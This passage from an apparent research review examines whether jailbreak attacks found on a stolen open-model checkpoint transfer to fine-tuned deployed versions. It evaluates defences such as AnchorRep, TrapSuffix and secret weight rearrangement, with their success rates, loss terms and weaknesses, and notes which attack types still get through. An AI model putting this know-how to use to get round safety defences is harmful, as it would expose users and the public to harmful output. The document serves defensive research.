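The eight main source models are small by commercial standards, and the newest dates from 2024. Tan and colleagues also ran the transfer-aimed search on Llama models with 70 billion weights, where its transfer success rate was 52% to 64%. They trained only adapters for these models because full fine-tuning was too expensive, and they warn that the result may not hold for fully fine-tuned models of that size.

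The main experiment also used light tuning, with a single pass through data for an ordinary task. That is realistic for a small company adapting an open model, but a large developer may continue training for months, with several rounds of reinforcement learning and new safety data. Transfer dropped after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which suggests that such changes would reduce it, but an experiment with one added stage can't show how several would combine.

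Most of the transfer success rates depend on an automated judge, a version of Llama 2 13B. Two people checked a random sample of 50 attacks that the judge had counted as successes on one Llama 2 7B variant. In 37 cases, the reply contained specific, usable harmful content. The other 13 replies were vague, incomplete or framed as role play, and none was nonsense. If that 74% held for all the successes on the variant, counting only clearly harmful replies would lower its transfer success rate from 69% to about 51%. The sample included no attacks that the judge had counted as failures, so the check couldn't find successes that the judge missed.

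None of these studies tests whether attacks developed on a commercial model's internal checkpoint work on the version customers use. The Gemini tests compare released products whose relationship outsiders can't verify, while Tan and colleagues built their own variants and tested them without the filters and account monitoring of a live service. A company could run this experiment with its own checkpoints and live service. It would need to rerun each attack several times on both models and report, for each request, how often at least one attack got through.

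## Whether a small deliberate change can stop attacks carrying over

Ordinary changes to a model stop only some attacks. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, 77% of attacks designed to transfer worked both on the source checkpoint and on a variant made with a task adapter. Supporters of the choice view expect an equally small change to stop far more attacks if the defender trains it for that purpose. Researchers have tried this with an adapter that alters how a model represents harmful requests, an adapter that sets decoys for automated searches, and a secret rearrangement of the weights before fine-tuning.

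### Moving harmful requests away from a reference model

AnchorRep, the defence designed by Wertheizer and colleagues, rests on their finding that attacks transfer more often between similar models within a family. The developer picks a second model as a fixed reference and trains a rank-32 adapter on every layer of its own model. Training uses 30 harmful requests, 500 passages of ordinary text and 200 harmless requests that sound risky, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU. The training loss has five terms:

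1. **Repulsion** lowers the CKA similarity between the two models' middle-layer activations on harmful requests.
2. **Refusal** rewards activations on harmful requests for pointing along a refusal direction, which the researchers calculate beforehand.
3. **Stability** penalises any movement of the activations away from their original values, five times as heavily for harmless text as for harmful requests.
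4. **Prediction** penalises changes in the model's next-word predictions on harmless text.
5. **Example refusals**, an optional term for models that refuse weakly, trains the model on written refusals.

In one pair of models, this training cut the similarity by 0.63 on harmful requests and changed it by only 0.01 on harmless text.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested the defence with 2,020 attacks developed on 20 source models using a standard automated search. They tried the attacks on five models, with and without the adapter, and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. They also measured how often each model refused 1,320 harmless requests that sound sensitive.

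| Model | Attacks that worked, unprotected | Attacks that worked, protected | Harmless requests refused, unprotected | Harmless requests refused, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.0% | 1.1% | 22% | 26% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.9% | 0.0% | 28% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 0.4% | 66% | 58% |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 52% | 51% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.1% | 1.0% | 50% | 56% |

Only Mistral started with an attack success rate high enough to fall much. The low starting rates of the other four don't show that they were safe, because the attacks in this set were weak. Attacks developed on Vicuna worked on Vicuna only 5% of the time, whereas another implementation of the same search succeeded 86% of the time.

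The unprotected Mistral was one of the 20 source models, so attacks developed on it reproduce the case of a stolen checkpoint. Of 100 such attacks, 77 worked on the unprotected model and 3 on the model protected with AnchorRep. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have stopped some of them too. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, 36% to 56% of the standard search's successful attacks also worked on ordinary fine-tuned variants. At that rate, about 28 to 43 of the 77 would have carried over. Far fewer attacks worked against AnchorRep, but a fair comparison would test the same Mistral attacks on an ordinary adapter of the same size.

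### Whether lower similarity explains the result

Wertheizer and colleagues describe the repulsion term as the core of the defence. They tested it by retraining the Mistral adapter with different repulsion weights and keeping the other terms fixed.

| Weight on repulsion | Similarity to the reference on harmful requests | Attacks from other models that worked | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
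|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repulsion) | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49 points |

Without repulsion, none of the transferred attacks worked, even though the similarity was twice as high as in the chosen version. The refusal terms alone were enough to stop the attacks, but they made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. Repulsion at the right strength removed most of that side effect, so Wertheizer and colleagues also call it a "containment mechanism". That description fits their results better than the claim that lower similarity stops transfer.

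Refusals of harmless requests rose and fell irregularly as the repulsion weight increased, so a good setting is hard to predict. The best weight also differs from model to model. The researchers used about 300 training runs to find their final configuration.

A developer worried about theft might use the stolen checkpoint as the reference, since the thief will search that model for attacks, but early comparisons suggest that this works less well. Wertheizer and colleagues report that references from the same family gave less protection than references from other families. In one case, using the unprotected model as the reference cut the success of attacks developed on it by 30 points, compared with 73 points for the best reference they tried on Mistral. This is a small obstacle because the developer can choose any reference. For example, the adapter that cut the success of attacks developed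 on Mistral from 77 to 3 used a Qwen model.

### Attacks that get past the adapter

The defence is much weaker if the thief also obtains the protected weights. Wertheizer and colleagues ran five kinds of attack directly on each model, with 100 harmful requests per attack. The table shows the success rates averaged over the five models.

| Attack developed on the model itself | Unprotected | Protected |
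|---|---|---|
| Standard automated search | 52% | 30% |
| Search limited to readable text | 41% | 15% |
| Repeated rewording of the request | 50% | 32% |
| Recasting the meaning of the request | 48% | 43% |
| Direct changes to the numbers that represent the words | 79% | 61% |

The adapter lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model, and raised it in none. On Mistral, the standard search still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76%. The 3% success rate measured for attacks carried over from the unprotected copy therefore applies only if the attacker doesn't have the new weights.

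The two attacks that change a request's wording or meaning matter most for a live service, because anyone who can send requests and read replies can use them without the stolen copy. They succeeded 66% and 58% of the time on the protected Mistral. AnchorRep therefore removes much of the advantage a thief gets from the stolen copy, but the service remains open to attacks that don't need it.

AnchorRep might also do worse against attacks that aim for transfer, as Circuit Breakers did. This earlier defence uses an adapter to disrupt the activations behind harmful replies. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests on Mistral and Llama 3, it held the success rate of standard-search attacks from other models to 1% or less. When Tan and colleagues tested it on fine-tuned variants with their transfer-aimed search, it reduced the average transfer success rate over eight source models only from 76% to 59%,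 and the rate for Llama 3 8B from 76% to 62%.

The results were also less uniform on a second set of harmful requests, where the share of successful attacks fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral but rose slightly on Qwen 1.5 14B, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

### Decoys for an automated search

*TrapSuffix*, by Du and colleagues, defends against attacks in which a program searches for text to add to a harmful request, guided by a score of how close the model is to complying. A small adapter distorts that score to steer the search towards strings containing the defender's decoy words. Those strings should either fail as attacks or be traceable.

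Write ℓ for the searcher's score, where a lower value means that the model is closer to complying. For each harmful request, training compares a random string with a copy of it that contains decoys. Two of the terms in the training loss are:

attraction = max(0, ℓ(decoy) − ℓ(random) + γ)

safety = *c* − ℓ(decoy)

The attraction term is zero only if the decoy string looks better to the searcher than the random string by at least the margin γ. The safety term, in which *c* is a constant, falls as the model moves away from complying with the decoy string.

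Du and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less than 0.01% of the time on average, and that the defence still works when the attacker knows the decoys. They could trace 87.9% of attacks. The adapter took up only about 16 megabytes.

Decoys explain why searching the protected model for attack strings fails. They don't affect a search of the stolen copy, because that copy has no adapter, so the strings it finds may not contain any decoy words. If those strings still fail on the deployed model, something other than the decoys must be stopping them.

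The two formulas suggest that training favors making the model less likely to comply after any string, random or decoy. If training raises both scores by the same amount, for example from 2 to 5, the attraction term stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the scores, while the safety term falls by 3. In effect, the adapter also receives general safety training against harmful requests with odd text attached, which an adapter trained for customer service does not.

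This would explain why a defensive adapter could stop attacks that an ordinary one lets through, and it would support the choice view. It would also mean that the decoys matter little in the theft case. Researchers could check this by training a third adapter of the same size on plain refusals of harmful requests followed by random strings, with no decoys, and running the stolen copy's attacks on it.

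Part of any drop in attack success on a protected model would happen without special training, because many attacks found by the standard search also fail after ordinary fine-tuning. A fair comparison uses an ordinary adapter tested on the same attack strings. Using the 77% transfer success rate for ordinary adapters as the baseline would exaggerate the difference, because that rate comes from a stronger search designed to find attacks that transfer.

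### Rearranging the weights in secret

Tan and colleagues propose a two-part secret transformation that changes many weights but leaves the model's output the same for every input.

The first part reorders the hidden units inside each layer's feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. If *P* is a matrix that shuffles the units, the new weights are

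*W*₁′ = *PW*₁ and *W*₂′ = *W*₂*P*ᵀ

The second matrix undoes the first one's shuffle, so the block's output is unchanged. The second part multiplies some numbers inside each attention head by random factors and divides others by the same factors, so the two changes cancel.

Tan and colleagues attacked variants of the transformed models using their search for attacks that transfer. On variants of Llama 2 7B, the transfer success rate was 18.2%, compared with 69.6% without the defence. Across all eight source models, the defence cut the average rate from 76% to 26%. None of the six existing defences they tested reduced transfer nearly as much.

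They attribute the result to the fine-tuned model having a different "representational basis" from the public one. The mathematics does not support this explanation, because the transformation changes numbers only inside a layer and leaves the activations that pass between layers exactly the same. Tan and colleagues' attack reads those activations. Their search succeeded on the original Llama 2 7B for 87% of requests, and all of those attacks would also work on the transformed copy before fine-tuning, because the two models give the same output.

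Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, and shuffling the hidden units cannot provide it. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error. Shuffling the hidden units shuffles their gradients in the same way, and the usual training methods update each weight separately. Fine-tuning the shuffled model produces a shuffled copy of the model that fine-tuning the original would have produced, apart from tiny rounding differences. Both models would respond to the same attacks in the same way.

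Rescaling is different. Take a minimal network with output *uvx*, where *x* is the input and *u* and *v* are weights. Replace the weights with

*u*′ = *au* and *v*′ = *v*/*a*

The output is unchanged. If η is the learning rate and *g* measures the error, one step of plain gradient descent normally changes *u* by −η*gvx*. In the rescaled network, it changes *u*′ by −η*gvx*/*a*. Dividing by *a* to convert back gives an effective change in *u* of

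−η*gvx*/*a*²

By the same reasoning, *v* changes *a*² times as much as before. With *a* = 3, one weight changes nine times more slowly and the other nine times faster. Most fine-tuning uses optimisers whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient. With these, the factor would be about 3 instead of 9.

Rescaling could therefore give each part of each attention head its own arbitrary learning rate, so that fine-tuning moves the variant further from its source. If this is what stops the attacks, the result supports the fragility view, because uneven fine-tuning would have broken them and secrecy would have little to do with it. Tan and colleagues found that varying the learning rate for the whole model hardly changed transfer, but that is a milder change than varying the rates arbitrarily within it.

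They do not test reordering and rescaling separately or state the range of the random factors, so some other difference in the set-up could be responsible. Fine-tuning one copy after reordering alone and another after rescaling alone would narrow the cause. If reordering alone still protected the model, the cause would have to be a difference in the set-up.

Tan and colleagues took the method from earlier work on preventing model merging, where it makes more sense. Merging averages two models' weights position by position, so shuffling one model's units ruins the average. A text attack doesn't use the positions of the weights, so there is less reason to expect shuffling to stop it.

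Tan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could guess the secret by applying random transformations to the source checkpoint, fine-tuning the results and using them as stand-ins for the deployed model. The best of ten guesses gave an average transfer success rate of 30% on three source models, compared with 25% on the same models without guessing. They take this as a sign that the secret is hard to recover. The result could also be explained by the exact secret being unimportant and the protection coming from the uneven training.

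### Costs to ordinary users

A model that refused everything would stop every jailbreak, so a defence also has to leave ordinary answers intact. On 1,320 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, AnchorRep changed the refusal rate by between −8 and +6 points. On a second set of harmless requests, the protected Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 13 points.

A defence can also make a model answer harmless requests with gibberish, which refusal counts miss. Wertheizer and colleagues introduced the benign garble rate, the share of harmless requests that get such replies. It was 0% for all five AnchorRep models. Circuit Breakers garbled 77% of replies on Llama 3 and 22% on Mistral. CRL, a defence that trains a model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless text, garbled 34% of Mistral's replies and cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58% to 26%. Attack success was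 low in all these cases, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the damage. The comparison probably favours AnchorRep, because the researchers tuned it over hundreds of runs but trained the rival defences mostly with their published settings.

AnchorRep is also sensitive to small errors in its settings. On Llama 3, moving the training target from layer 16 to layer 15 raised the success rate of attacks built on the model itself from 1% to 21%, compared with 5% for the unprotected model. On Phi-3, targeting a slightly earlier layer left attack success at zero but garbled 48% of replies to harmless requests. A developer would have to repeat these checks for every model.

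AnchorRep also sometimes produces what Wertheizer and colleagues call "hollow compliance", in which the model appears to go along with a harmful request but writes about invented products or shifts into safety advice. This is safer than a real answer, but an automated judge may count it as a successful attack, and a user with a legitimate but sensitive question might get a fluent reply with no useful content.

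The secret rearrangement had little effect on the tasks Tan and colleagues measured. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with it and 28.3% without it. The share of generated programs with valid syntax fell from 83% to 80% on one coding dataset and from 100% to 96% on another.

### Losing the protection

All three defences depend on a difference between the thief's copy and the deployed model, which disappears if the thief steals the protected weights. Even the secret transformation would then offer no protection, because the thief could search for attacks directly on the stolen weights without recovering the secret.

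A customer who fine-tunes a protected model might weaken the defence without noticing, because AnchorRep works partly by strengthening activations along a refusal direction, and ordinary fine-tuning can shift that direction. The developer can reduce the risk by training the defensive adapter last and retraining it after each update, which takes only half an hour on one GPU. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to do this for every customer's variant.

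Because a defensive adapter takes little compute to train, a thief who has the source checkpoint and knows the published method could train one on it and search the resulting model for attacks. Those attacks would be useful against the deployed model if models hardened in the same way share weaknesses.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it. They developed attacks against a system with one purifier and tried them unchanged on systems with others. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 4 steps on a 255-step scale, yet succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, across purifiers that worked by filtering, compression or image generation. All the systems had the same classifier, which might explain some of the transfer, but Wang and colleagues point out that attacks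 developed with weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger ones.

These results may not carry over to text. In the closest evidence for chat models, Chang and colleagues found that two copies of one pretrained model, given the same safety training, were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. Two AnchorRep adapters trained on one checkpoint with one reference model could be just as alike, so retraining after a theft might do little to stop attacks carrying over. A developer could test this by training two protected copies with different reference models, developing attacks on one and running them on the other.
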